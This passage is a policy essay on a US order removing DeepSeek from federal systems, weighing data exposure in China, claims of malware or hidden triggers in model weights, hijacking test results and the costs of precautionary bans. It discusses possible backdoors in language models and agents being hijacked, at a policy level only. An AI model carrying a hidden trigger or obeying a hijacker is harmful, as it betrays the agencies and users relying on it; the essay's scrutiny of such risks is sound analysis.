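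The order's legal basis is a 2018 act on supply chain security, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) explains. An inter-agency council that reviews supply chain risks recommended the order, which also covers other companies' products if they use "DeepSeek implementations". It excludes national security systems, which other authorities are responsible for.

Most of the department's reasons concern data exposure. DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the law gives the state extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. It collects personal information when people create accounts, and what officials type into its applications could reach the Chinese government. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* quotes the department's concern about a possible "transfer of sensitive data to the PRC". An honest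 company with no hidden trigger in its model could create the same risk by obeying its own country's law.

The order also makes claims about the models. MeriTalk reports a warning that they could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content, which any language model can do. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes a less careful warning from the department: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Malware is software written to do harm, so by writing "other", the department counts deliberate sabotage as a kind of vulnerability. The support that follows is research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are a good reason to delete the app, but they are not evidence about the weights, which an agency could run on its own servers without the app.

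The case for such a ban is that waiting for proof could be very expensive. As a simple rule, an agency should stop using a product if

$$p \times L > C$$

where *p* is the additional probability of serious harm compared with the best replacement, *L* is the size of the loss, and *C* is the cost of switching. Suppose a leak would cost $500 million and switching would cost $2 million. The ban then pays for itself if the product adds more than 0.4 percentage points to the probability of a leak. On ICD 203's scale, an event with a probability of 0.4% wouldn't even qualify as "remote". Backdoors make up only part of *p*, alongside ordinary data collection and the risk that an outsider hijacks an agent. Tests can't rule out a well-hidden trigger either, and an agency that has another good model available gives up little by being cautious.

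The same reasoning can support Booz Allen's proposal that the government block untrusted models, but the proposal needs to define "untrusted". A definition based on the developer's nationality would fit poorly with Booz Allen's own results, in which Kimi's code was less vulnerable than Claude's. A rule based on provenance, hijacking tests and where the data goes would be easier to defend, and some American models might fail it.

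Critics of precautionary bans have good arguments too. The rule above can justify banning almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough, and a government that wants to protect its own companies has a motive to imagine a large one. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning made a similar complaint about the DeepSeek order, telling Reuters that China opposes "the over-generalization of national security" and the politicisation of technology and trade. China has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the complaint is partly fair. Other Chinese companies' services may also keep users' data in China under the same laws, yet the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. The department may have reasons for starting with DeepSeek, and it would help to know them.

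A ban can also make it harder to find out whether it was necessary. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reported in June 2025 that the need for research exceptions complicated an earlier attempt in Congress to ban the technology. CAISI belongs to a civilian department, so the new order could prevent it from testing DeepSeek's models unless it gets an exception. Agencies can request one, for example to protect essential work, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). But requests were due within 60 days of the order being issued. If that period began with the signature, it ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public could read the order. However, the secretary has to review the order every year.

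The strength of the case for restricting DeepSeek depends on what an agency would be running. For the app and online service, exposure and law are enough, and proof that the weights were clean would make little difference. The concerns about exposure don't apply to weights on a government computer with no route to the internet. The remaining concerns are hijacking, poor code, biased answers and the chance of a hidden trigger, and many other models carry some of the same risk. The Indian Express reports that Cohere has asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions cover models running on government computers. This order's wording about third-party products suggests that it may cover them, in which case it would apply most broadly where its stated reasons are weakest.

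The department could have given separate reasons for the service and the weights. If it has no evidence of sabotage, an honest version might read:

> We are removing DeepSeek's online services because they store users' data in China, where the state has extensive powers to obtain it. We are also removing copies that run on our own computers, because some of DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack in tests than the alternatives, and no current test can rule out every kind of hidden behaviour. We have no evidence that anyone planted a backdoor in these models, and this decision is not a finding that anyone did. Agencies may keep isolated copies for security research.

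If the department has secret evidence that a backdoor was planted, it could replace the sentence saying it has no such evidence with a statement that the decision rests partly on classified information. Reporters would then know to ask about that information and would have no reason to treat the ban itself as proof.
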